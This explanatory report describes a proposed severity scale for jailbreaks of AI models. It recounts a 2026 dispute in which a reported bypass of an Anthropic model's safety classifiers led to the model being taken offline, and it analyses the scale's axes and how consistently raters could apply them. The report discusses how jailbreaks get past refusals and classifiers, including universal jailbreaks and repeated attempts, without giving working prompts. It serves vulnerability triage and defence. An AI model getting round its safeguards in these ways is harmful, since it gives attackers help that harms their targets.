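# How the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak severity ratings could be used in vulnerability handling at AI labs

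## What is a jailbreak severity rating, and why did AI companies want one?

A jailbreak severity rating grades how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should refuse. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are large American AI developers, released the first version of a common rating scheme. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a CVSS-style system. CVSS is the 0-to-10 score that security teams give to software flaws.

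An AI company hears about jailbreaks from its own testers, outside researchers and occasionally other AI companies, and it cannot treat every report as an emergency. It has to triage them, which means sorting them by urgency and deciding who acts on them and when. That requires some way to judge severity, and in June 2026 it became clear that there was no shared standard. The US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged the same jailbreak so differently that Anthropic's newest public model went offline for nearly three weeks.

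### Why jailbreaks do not go away

Safeguards are the layers of protection that prevent misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. They also restrict who can use the riskier capabilities, and they monitor usage afterwards for signs of abuse. Each layer misses some attacks, so developers hope that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another.

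Harmful requests are hard to identify in cybersecurity because the same request can come from a company checking its own code for holes or from a thief checking somebody else's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company gave the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which inconveniences legitimate users.

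The margin also means that jailbreaks vary widely in what they achieve. A minor one extracts an answer from inside the margin, where the answer was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an early example, a prompt from the first months of ChatGPT that worked equally well on questions about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

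According to CNAS, the basic reason companies can't fix every jailbreak is that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and it can only approximate the line between them. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but the model will still answer some requests it should refuse, and an attacker only needs to find them.

Tests in 2026 have had mixed results. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacks that a developer commissions on its own system) had produced no universal jailbreak of its latest defences, only narrower ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

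The newest models can still be jailbroken. The security firm Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. These chances are small, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, which they surely are not quite, about fifty tries against the first model or twelve against the second would give even odds of success. The research organisation FAR.AI therefore tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

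Anthropic considers a fully jailbreak-proof model "probably impossible". If that is right, the sensible aim is to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, detect them quickly, and fix the serious ones first. Setting that order requires knowing which ones are serious.

### The Forum and its authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the announcements listed on the Forum's *Publications* page. The same six firms were its members when its executive director testified to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Members' fees pay for the Forum and their representatives make up its board, according to its *Our mission* page. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, though it does no lobbying.

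The Forum has little authority over its members. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research on AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of funding. These criteria don't require members to adopt the Forum's recommendations, and they set no penalty for ignoring them. Under these terms, a lab that gave a jailbreak the worst possible rating and then did nothing about it for a month would not have to answer to the Forum, though it might have to answer to its customers, to regulators and to the press. The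 Forum also seems unlikely to publish a standard that its members strongly dislike, since they fund and oversee it.

### What CVSS does for software, and why it fits jailbreaks poorly

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions: whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a victim has to click on something, and how badly it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. A formula then converts the answers into a score. The score means roughly the same thing to different security teams, and a company can use it to set rules, such as repairing every flaw rated above 9 within days.

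Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. The harm falls on whomever the attacker targets with the model's help, while the model itself keeps running and its data stays where it was. A software flaw is in particular lines of code and usually behaves the same way every time, whereas a jailbreak may work on one try in ten, and may become less effective or stop working when the developer retrains a classifier. The worst mismatch is that a jailbreak's seriousness depends on things outside the model, which the basic CVSS questions don't cover. If a free tool or a weaker model already gives the same help, the jailbreak adds nothing, and what free tools can do changes from month to month.

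The comparison is still useful. In July 2026, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the security practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, looked for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. Some jailbreak scores also existed already. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding jailbreaks, has its own scale from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score reflects how many models and vendors a tactic affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. But a single programme's scale does little to help a government and a lab that have to agree on how serious a jailbreak is.

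### The Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which it rated better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model.

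Within days, Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to Cai and Haslett's Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), though PBS dated the warning to Friday. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic before that, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

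On Friday 12 June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the model. Officials spent some 24 hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, with several tense calls to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Such orders normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. This one barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed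 the Commerce Department had sent the order. CNAS notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What each side said the jailbreak enabled

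On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without any jailbreak. By 30 June it had more detail. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic had then given the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos and had only reached into the safety margin.

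The government said much less in public about what the jailbreak could do. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics. CNAS quotes the administration as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" reported the jailbreak, which speaks to the source's credibility but doesn't describe the danger. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, criticized Anthropic's conduct. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, he said the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

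Much of the quarrel seems to have come from the two sides measuring different things. Anthropic had assured officials that Fable 5 was safe to release, and within days somebody had bypassed its guardrails. To an official, that looks like a broken promise about a dangerous product, regardless of what the model then produced. Anthropic measured what an attacker gained over tools that anyone could already use, and found almost no gain. Both views can be right, but without an agreed scale there was no way to say which measure should decide whether a model stays online.

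The terminology was inconsistent too. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the bypass did not amount to a "jailbreak" that would let people use the model without its guardrails. Anthropic's statement that day stressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But its own documentation for the model, as CNAS reports, recorded that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Both can be true if that jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, but that depends heavily on how "universal" is defined. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if it works across many requests, even in unrelated domains, while Anthropic's definition required it to cover a wide range of cyber capabilities.

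Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best evidence on record about severity, because it names the models and other testers could repeat it. But it came eighteen days after the order, and from the company with the most to lose. On 26 June, CNAS still described the exact severity as contested.

A rating might not have kept Fable 5 online. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor: the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic had sued over it on 9 March, according to a chronology in the Miami Herald. A rating would not have fixed that, and CNAS concedes that even a standing process for assessing jailbreaks would leave the decision with the government. But an agreed measure would at least have given both sides the same question on the first afternoon, and one that testers can answer, which is whether weaker models could do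 what Fable 5 had done.

### From the dispute to a common scale

On 18 June, with both models still offline, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) cited two unnamed officials as saying that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework to assess the severity of security flaws in new models and guide possible government intervention. According to a summary in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), the talks covered how far a jailbreak had bypassed the safeguards, what capabilities it had exposed and what the real-world consequences were.

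When the controls were lifted on 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Amazon, whose report had started the affair, was therefore helping to write the scale for judging later reports. Anthropic said the framework was needed because developers had no agreed standard for which findings to work on first, and governments had none for when to act. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a common scoring system and a shared playbook for responding.

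Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a severity rating. Its statement of 12 June warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. A scale that gives narrow jailbreaks a low score offers some protection against such recalls. The company's main defence in June, that other tools could do the same, also became one of the proposed criteria, called capability gain. The criterion is reasonable, and a security team with no stake might well have chosen it, but Anthropic wrote the first draft just after spending nearly three weeks arguing that a jailbreak of its own model was minor.

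Anthropic outlined its proposal on 30 June 2026. The fuller version, the July draft, was public by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In early September, the Forum's publications page listed no document on jailbreak severity. The Forum had published its first version, the November framework, by 10 November, the date of Ferreira's report.

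## How does the rating work?

The November framework grades jailbreaks on at least three things: how much capability they give an attacker, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy. The headline of Ferreira's Tom's Hardware report on the release lists these three. The July draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) proposal that Anthropic wrote with industry partners, has close counterparts called capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. Its fourth axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

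It is unclear from the reporting whether the Forum kept discoverability. The Forum may have dropped it or merged it with ease of deployment, or the headline may be incomplete. The scope may also have changed, since the July draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, while the headline refers to AI jailbreaks in general. The only confirmed difference between the two documents is that Anthropic published an early draft under its own name and invited criticism, while the Forum released a first version as an industry body. The July draft is the source for the levels, the arithmetic and the rules on exceptions, any of which the Forum may have changed since.

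A jailbreak rating applies after someone has got past a model's safeguards, when the developer has to work out how much of the model's dangerous capability an attacker can now reach. The risk frameworks of the Forum's members apply earlier. They set capability thresholds for a whole model, and the developer adds safeguards if the model crosses one and could enable serious harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published such a framework, and all of them treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. When Anthropic announced the work on jailbreak ratings in June, it named three uses for a shared standard: triaging new findings, launching highly capable models more safely, and describing risks consistently to government and industry partners.

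According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum was already looking for common approaches to risk thresholds in cybersecurity. It also has experts review everything it publishes on AI and cyber threats, because such publications can create security risks. Its published examples of rated jailbreaks will probably stay vague for the same reason.

### What the July draft covers

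Anthropic published the draft with a list of what the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. The list sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), can do serious harm but are also part of a professional tester's everyday work. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, help defenders more than attackers. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

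The cyber classifiers do not cover some kinds of misuse, such as fraud without malware, cheating at games and solving captchas, though Anthropic blocks some of these with other classifiers. Anthropic also sees no cyber risk in someone getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), since the company publishes its system prompts itself.

The draft's categories sort requests by whom they tend to help, while its rating measures how much better off a particular jailbreak leaves an attacker. A jailbreak that reaches a prohibited use is therefore not always severe. Suppose a jailbreak gets Fable 5 to write crude ransomware no better than what criminals can already download. The request is in the worst category, but the jailbreak would get the lowest rating because the attacker has gained nothing.

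For vulnerability finding, the category and the rating do match. Anthropic considers it low-risk to search for flaws that other widely available models can find, arguing that a report of a flaw is worth more to the people who can repair it than to those who might exploit it. It also notes that the US government has long favoured responsible disclosure. It tries to block searches for flaws that those models can't find. The same request can therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one as other models catch up, and a jailbreak that unlocks it loses its capability gain at the same time.

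### The four axes

Under the July draft, a reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score or a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4, the maximum) | Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere (0) |
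| Breadth | The technique works for many targets, tasks or types of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability (0) |
| Ease of weaponization | The technique works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try | The technique takes skilled prompting and many retries (low) |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (0) |

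To score capability gain, the reviewer compares what the jailbroken model produces with what attackers could already get from resources such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit frameworks. Anthropic's outline of 30 June, which Resilient Cyber reprinted, also lists weaker AI models among the alternatives. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model reports a hundred flaws in a program and only three are real, someone with expertise has to pick out the three, and an attacker who can do that has less need for the model.

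Anthropic reserves the top score for jailbreaks that help experts, which is debatable. Speeding up experts is dangerous because they can do the most damage, but there are far more novices, and a model that turned thousands of them into competent hackers might do more harm in total. According to Mitchell's summary of the draft, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. But a jailbreak that only helped novices would need more points on other axes to reach the same overall rating.

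Anthropic gives two reasons for scoring breadth. A technique that generalizes lets an attacker hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale. A broad jailbreak is also more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack. A universal jailbreak would presumably score at or near the top of this axis. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores nothing on it, however serious that vulnerability is.

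A reviewer scores ease of weaponization by how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the jailbreak recipe would need to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic counts skill at hacking under capability gain and skill at handling language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that produces professional-quality work only after days of prompting therefore scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. One that works the first time for anybody but produces beginner-level material scores low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization.

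Discoverability has at least one step between its extremes, since Mitchell mentions techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find. As worded, both extremes can apply to the same jailbreak. If a trusted researcher stumbles on a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it privately, it qualifies for the full score because anyone could stumble on it again, and for a 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The full score seems safer, because a jailbreak that can be rediscovered in an afternoon is unlikely to stay secret for long.

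All four axes treat the model as an attacker's tool, and none covers what the model itself has access to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a far bigger problem in a model that can act on a company's production systems by itself than in a customer-service chatbot.

### From four scores to a level

The reviewer adds up the four scores, and higher totals give higher provisional levels. The levels are CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Mitchell describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a website's input fields, is a CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

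Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below it, but doesn't specify the multiple. If the multiple were five, a CJS-4 would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, so a lab would do better to resolve one CJS-4 report than a hundred CJS-1 reports.

Simple addition looks crude, but it suits a scale like this. The risk from a jailbreak is plausibly something like a product: the harm that one attack can do, times the number of attacks the technique works for, times the number of people able to obtain and use it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

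log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit". Adding the points would be exactly right if every point on every axis represented the same multiple of risk, but Anthropic doesn't claim that level of precision.

A zero in one factor makes a product zero, but not a sum. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have adds no risk, even if it is public and works on the first try for every task. Under plain addition, it would still get points for being public, easy and broad. The draft therefore has a special rule that if capability gain is 0, the reviewer stops there and rates the finding CJS-0. A 0 on any other axis rightly doesn't stop the scoring, because a secret technique can leak and a single flaw can do enormous damage if it is in widely used software.

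Under the special rule, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is rated CJS-0 whatever it scores on the other three axes. If a reviewer changes the gain from 0 to 1, those scores start to count, and the rating of a public, easy and broad jailbreak could rise by more than one level. Deciding whether the gain is zero or just small is therefore probably the reviewer's most consequential judgement. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do what was enabled by the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline in June, which would mean a gain of 0 and a rating of CJS-0. A reviewer who saw even a slight gain would have had to score the other three axes too.

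Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can also make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak prompt that is widely available online and gives anyone a little help on any task could get the same total as a secret, laborious jailbreak that helps experts break into one kind of system. Many security teams would worry more about the second, and the draft gives them a way to act on that concern.

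### Raising a level, and never lowering it

Reviewers can raise the computed level if they think the scores understate the real-world risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives some reasons for raising it and allows for others. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to warrant a response on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may exploit a fundamental capability of the model, so a fix will take a long time. Or it may be materially worse when combined with other open findings.

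The one-way rule is useful when a lab rates jailbreaks of its own models, because the lab will often prefer a lower number and can't get one by citing special circumstances after the calculation. It can still lower the result beforehand by scoring an axis low. This is easiest with capability gain, where a favourable comparison with a weaker model can by itself bring the score to 0. Anybody checking a lab's rating should first ask which other models the lab tried, on which tasks, and how much help those models needed.

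Whether reviewers can raise a CJS-0 is less clear. The general rule lets them raise any computed level, but a capability gain of 0 ends the scoring before there is a total. The question would surely come up, because a jailbreak that adds nothing by itself may be one link in a chain, and Anthropic lists chains among its reasons for raising a level. It seems more sensible to read the rules as letting reviewers raise a CJS-0, since otherwise a lab could dismiss each link separately and never rate the chain.

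### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real software flaw. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw is in some versions of Log4j 2, a Java library, and lets hackers run virtually any code they want on affected systems. IBM estimates that about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. The flaw has a CVSS score of 10, the maximum.

Anthropic describes three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it. The jailbreak then gives the attacker a capability nobody else has, so Anthropic treats it as more severe. In the other case, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the rating falls to CJS-0. The model does the same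 thing in every case, but the baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has changed.

The flaw's CVSS score is still 10 because CVSS describes the flaw itself, and a server that still runs a vulnerable version of Log4j is as exposed as it ever was. The CJS level describes what the jailbreak adds, which is nothing once the flaw is common knowledge. The output of a CJS-0 jailbreak may still be very dangerous, but the attacker could have obtained it without the jailbreak.

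The answer also depends on what the model did. Telling an attacker today that Log4Shell exists doesn't help them, but giving them a working exploit for a flaw made public this morning may help a good deal. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically because attackers can sometimes build them from public vulnerability reports or patches.

A jailbreak's rating can fall over time without breaking the rule that a level can't drop below its floor, if the floor applies only to a particular assessment. Reviewers can't use their discretion to go below the level they have just computed, but when they score the jailbreak again against newer tools, they compute a new level, which may be lower. Every rating therefore needs a date. It should also list the tools and models the reviewer used for comparison, because without that list nobody can tell six months later whether the baseline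 has changed.

Because the baseline moves, anything that makes a capability available to everyone lowers the rating of every jailbreak that unlocks it. Suppose a company released a powerful hacking model without safeguards. A jailbreak that extracted the same help from a guarded model would then drop to CJS-0, or close to it. The lower rating is correct for a lab deciding what to fix first, since fixing that jailbreak would no longer deny attackers much. But it would badly mislead a government trying to judge how dangerous AI has become, because the ratings would fall as the danger grew.

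### One jailbreak, scored three times

A hypothetical case shows how ratings on the axes can vary independently. A researcher spends four months developing a jailbreak and reports it privately to the lab. The jailbreak gets the model to find serious flaws in several kinds of software as well as a human expert can, and much better than any public tool can. Someone who knows the technique can make it work on the second try.

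The jailbreak's capability gain is 4, the maximum. Its breadth is well above 0, and its ease of weaponization is high. Discoverability is 0 because the technique took months of specialist work and a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Weeks later, someone posts the technique online, and discoverability rises to its full score. A year after that, free tools can find the same flaws.

| Axis | While confidential | After the leak | When free tools catch up |
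|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | *b* | *b* | no score needed |
| Ease of weaponization | *e* | *e* | no score needed |
| Discoverability | 0 | *d* | no score needed |
| Result | 4 + *b* + *e* | 4 + *b* + *e* + *d* | CJS-0 |

The leak changes only one score. The model still gives the same help on the same tasks. Ease of weaponization also stays the same because the reviewer had already assumed the attacker knew the jailbreak, but it would go up if someone posted a simpler version that required no skill.

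The leak may also raise the level, depending on what the total was before. If the total was near the top of its band, it would cross into the next one, and the jailbreak would then count as several times more serious. But if the jailbreak was already a CJS-4, the highest level, its level would stay the same even though the leak may be a serious problem for the lab. A team that tracked only the level would see no change, so it makes sense to record the four scores as well.

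After the leak, capability gain still has to be measured against what attackers could do if the jailbreak did not exist. Once the technique is public, anybody can get expert-level help from the jailbroken model. If reviewers counted the jailbroken model as an existing tool, capability gain would fall to 0 and the rating would drop sharply just when the danger was greatest. Anthropic evidently doesn't intend this, since it rates the publicly shared prompt in its own examples as CJS-4.

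The right rating is less clear if another researcher then reports a different jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities while the leaked one still works. Rating the new one CJS-0 would be unwise, even though it adds nothing to what attackers can already do, because it would become valuable to them once the lab fixed the leaked one. Reviewers would do better to leave every open jailbreak of the model out of the baseline, and to compare each new report with what the model does when its safeguards hold and what other tools can do.

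Once free tools can do what the original jailbreak made possible, the reviewer scores its capability gain at 0 and stops, even though the jailbreak is still public, still works on several kinds of software, and still takes only two tries.

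## Would two raters give the same jailbreak the same score?

Two careful reviewers could easily give the same jailbreak different scores. To use the July draft, a reviewer has to estimate what attackers can already do and how easily they could obtain the technique, and reviewers with different information will make different estimates. Anthropic published example ratings with the draft but reported no trial in which separate reviewers scored the same jailbreaks.

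A useful rating has to be both reliable, meaning different reviewers reach similar scores, and valid, meaning jailbreaks with higher scores are more dangerous. If reviewers rated every jailbreak CJS-2, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't show which jailbreaks are more dangerous.

### What security teams learned from CVSS

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and many of their complaints are about validity. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS measures "theoretical severity in a vacuum". The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, or how much the business depends on it. The newsletter cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, as showing that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than picking flaws at random. A team can fix only some of its flaws each month,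 and if attackers' choices have little to do with severity scores, a team that starts with the highest scores will spend much of its time on flaws that nobody was going to exploit.

Practitioners added the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to fill part of this gap. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features and data from organisations that watch for attacks. A team might then fix a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 and a 40% chance of exploitation before one with a score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance. According to Resilient Cyber, version 3 of EPSS can help a company cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs.

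EPSS also makes predictions that people can check. If it gives each of a thousand flaws a 5% chance of being exploited within a month, it predicts that attackers will exploit about fifty of them. If they exploit two hundred, the estimates were too low and the developers can correct the model. Nobody can check a CVSS score of 7 or a CJS-3 rating this way, because neither predicts a particular event.

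The July draft does account for likelihood, through ease of weaponization and discoverability, but the reviewer judges both without records of actual attacks. Labs could eventually use such records, and they are better placed than software vendors to collect them. An attack on a software flaw happens on the victim's machines, where the vendor may never see it, while anyone jailbreaking a hosted model has to send the prompts to the lab or its cloud partner. A lab could count how often a technique turned up in the months after a report and compare the count with the discoverability score. This would be a start, although the count would miss attempts that the lab's monitoring failed to recognise, and a few dozen jailbreaks would be far too few to train anything like EPSS.

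EPSS doesn't account for what a particular organisation would lose in an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now uses a third system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), instead of CVSS as the basis for federal repair mandates. SSVC users work through a decision tree, with questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Resilient Cyber concludes that no single score is enough and that companies should combine several scores with knowledge of their own systems. It also predicts that most companies won't do this for jailbreaks, because most never did it for CVSS. If that is right, many customers and officials will rely on the lab's score alone, so it matters whether another reviewer would have given the same one.

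### Software scores applied to attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks. They used four existing scales: CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The scores varied very little from one attack to the next. Factors tied to a specific context or to a fixed list of answers, like those in CVSS, were especially bad at telling attacks apart, and more general factors did better. A lab that used such a scale for triage would give most of its reports similar scores.

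Some of this sameness may come from how the study scored the attacks. Having experts score 56 attacks on four scales could have taken months or years, so the researchers had three language models do it and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. They then averaged the three scores for each factor and rounded to the nearest unit, and both steps remove variation. The study also can't show how often human experts would agree, since no group of experts scored the attacks independently.

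In a preliminary check of their method that is more relevant to that question, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine known software flaws and compared the answers with published assessments. The CVSS answers all matched for seven of the flaws, but the SSVC answers all matched for only one. In total, 2 of the 68 CVSS answers and 9 of the 36 SSVC answers differed from the published ones.

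The close CVSS match is weak evidence of reliability, because the models may have seen the published scores in training. One of the two mismatches also shows how much a single answer can change a score. The published assessment put the privilege level needed to exploit the flaw at high, and the models' output put it at low. Under the CVSS formula, that difference alone raises the score from 7.2 to 8.8.

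The SSVC mismatches are a worse sign for jailbreak ratings because SSVC's questions, such as those about current exploitation and usefulness to attackers, are closer to the July draft's questions than most of CVSS is. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, and note that two of the flaws had become less active. Nine flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits a plausible pattern in which questions about the state of the world are more useful than questions about the flaw itself but harder to answer consistently.

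### Where reviewers would disagree

Raters will probably disagree least about ease of weaponization because they can test it. They can give the jailbreak's instructions to several people who have never seen them and count how many tries each person needs to make it work.

Reviewers can also test breadth, once they agree on what to count. Anthropic asks how many distinct "targets, tasks, or attack types" a technique works on, and these counts can differ widely. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find one type of flaw in a hundred programs. It works on a hundred targets but only one type of attack, so one reviewer could put it near the top of the axis and another near the bottom.

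Capability gain depends much more on judgement, because reviewers need a shared view of what attackers can already do. The July draft's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources". A rival lab's model could be one of those, but it is unclear whether reviewers should consider what it can do with its safeguards working or once jailbroken. If everything a jailbroken GPT-5.5 can do counts as already available, jailbreaking any similar model adds almost nothing, and each lab can excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to other labs' jailbreaks. If reviewers count only what GPT-5.5 can do with its safeguards working, the same jailbreak might score a 2 or a 3.

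Reviewers would also have to decide which attackers to assume. A criminal group with paid tools and experienced staff can already do much more than a bored student.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described a "baselining challenge" as an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. In February 2026, the Forum still considered it challenging to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks. Those thresholds apply to whole models, but rating a jailbreak's capability gain also requires a baseline.

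The Fable 5 dispute shows how widely two assessments can differ. It predates the July draft, so it isn't a fair test of that draft. But the draft would not have resolved the disagreement unless both sides had first agreed on which models and tasks to compare.

To score discoverability, raters have to guess what other people know or could find out. A lab sees its own incoming reports and usage records, an outside researcher sees public forums, and an intelligence agency may know what criminal groups are trading. All three could score the axis honestly and get different answers. None of them could show that attackers don't have the technique, since attackers who have it will usually keep quiet. Reviewers can at least check whether a standard red-teaming effort finds the technique. Duplicate reports would also be useful evidence, because a jailbreak that three researchers independently send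 in within a month can't be very hard to find.

### What a one-point disagreement does to the total

Suppose four reviewers score the same jailbreak. They agree on breadth and ease of weaponization, and on each of the other two axes, everyone scores within one point of Reviewer A. For illustration, suppose that CJS-1 covers totals from 1 to 4, CJS-2 from 5 to 8, CJS-3 from 9 to 12, and CJS-4 everything higher.

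| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 7 | scoring stops |
| Illustrative level | CJS-2 | CJS-3 | CJS-2 | CJS-0 |

Reviewer B scores the jailbreak one point higher than Reviewer A on two axes, which raises the total from 7 to 9 and the level from CJS-2 to CJS-3. Each level spans four points, so a two-point gap puts two reviewers on different levels half the time. Because the levels are exponential, a small disagreement can look like a very large difference in danger.

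Reviewers A and C reach the same total but disagree about both capability gain and discoverability, so someone comparing only their levels would wrongly conclude that they saw the jailbreak the same way. Reviewer D differs from Reviewer A by only one point, on capability gain, but ends up two levels lower because a score of 0 on that axis stops the scoring.

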